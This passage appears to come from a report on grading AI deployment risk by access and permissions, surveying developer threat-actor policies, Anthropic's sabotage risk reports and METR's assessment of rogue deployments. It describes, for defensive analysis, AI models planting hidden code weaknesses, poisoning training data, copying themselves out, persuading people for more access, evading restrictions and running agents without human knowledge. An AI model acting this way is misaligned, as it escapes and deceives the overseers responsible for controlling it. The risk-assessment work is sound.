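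The framework's weak point is that a grade based on context, affordances and permissions can miss differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly the same deployment against Zero Energy by those measures, but only GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this by listing a more capable model as a reason to reassess, and by including the system's capabilities when they consider what an affordance would unlock. But an operator who follows this approach is judging capabilities again, which the framework was meant to avoid as far as possible.

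Permissions also have to be enforced to limit a system. A system lacks an affordance while software blocks the action, but if only its instructions forbid the action, it still has the affordance and may use it. A cautious operator would therefore grade by what the system can technically do. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that future systems might persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the restrictions on their own. A grade for one deployment would also miss anything left over from an earlier one, such as the accounts that AISI's agents passed on to later runs.

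### What developers publish about attackers

Current practice lags behind all four approaches, even for human attackers. For *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by 21 April 2026. He looked only at people who might misuse models. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no such actor. The other nine mostly use phrases such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them.

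Magic, a developer of coding models, gives the most specific description in its 2024 policy: a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. This person has no obvious place on RAND's scale, because the budget matches a crime syndicate's but the headcount matches an amateur's. Google DeepMind is the only developer in the survey that cites a RAND category. It argues in its policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal the weights. It thus applies the category to theft, as RAND intended.

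Vague descriptions of attackers affect testing. Zhang's example is the number of attempts that evaluators allow a model. The imagined attacker's time and money determine whether one success in five tries or one in a hundred is the realistic measure, but most of the policies don't specify either. He also notes that major developers that release their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such policies.

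### What developers publish about their own systems

When the AI system is itself the threat, Anthropic's risk reports come closest to stating a starting position. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, treats sabotage by a model as a separate threat. The company's report on Claude Opus 4.6 from the same month defines sabotage as the work of a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization", and notes that Anthropic uses the model heavily for coding and generating data. The April update on Claude Mythos Preview has almost the same definition. But "powerful" doesn't grade the model's access, because it could apply equally to a model that edits one team's code and to one that manages the training cluster.

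METR (2026), which reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, lists the eight routes to harm that Anthropic considered. They include the model planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models, copying itself out of the company, and sabotaging decisions inside governments. Anthropic estimated the strength of the factors that make each route less likely. Each route requires a particular kind of access. For example, a model that can't change training data can't poison it directly, however skilled it is. The list could therefore easily be turned into an access profile.

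The rating Anthropic publicises is for risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's August report raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. SiliconANGLE explains that this category covers a model that has access to an organisation's systems and tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

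This kind of risk rating can therefore rise even if no system's access changes, and it could stay level as access grows if safeguards improve at the same time. It is a reasonable summary for the public but a poor guide for deciding which logins to cancel.

The same coverage describes access more exactly, though only for one task. Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the August report and gave it access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the company's codebase. Most of that sounds like read access, which is low on the access scale, but few employees anywhere can read so much. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists another section of the August report, about unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that graded deployments by access would have had reason to look for such agents first.

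METR has come nearer than any developer to grading what AI systems could reach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and then how well such a deployment would withstand different degrees of security and monitoring. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

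That grade is a judgement about what systems could do from their actual positions, and METR could make it only because the companies shared private information. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this included how they used their most capable models internally. But the grade covers the four companies' agents in general, so a security manager can't tell from it which of her own agents to worry about. It also applies only to the period METR assessed. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.
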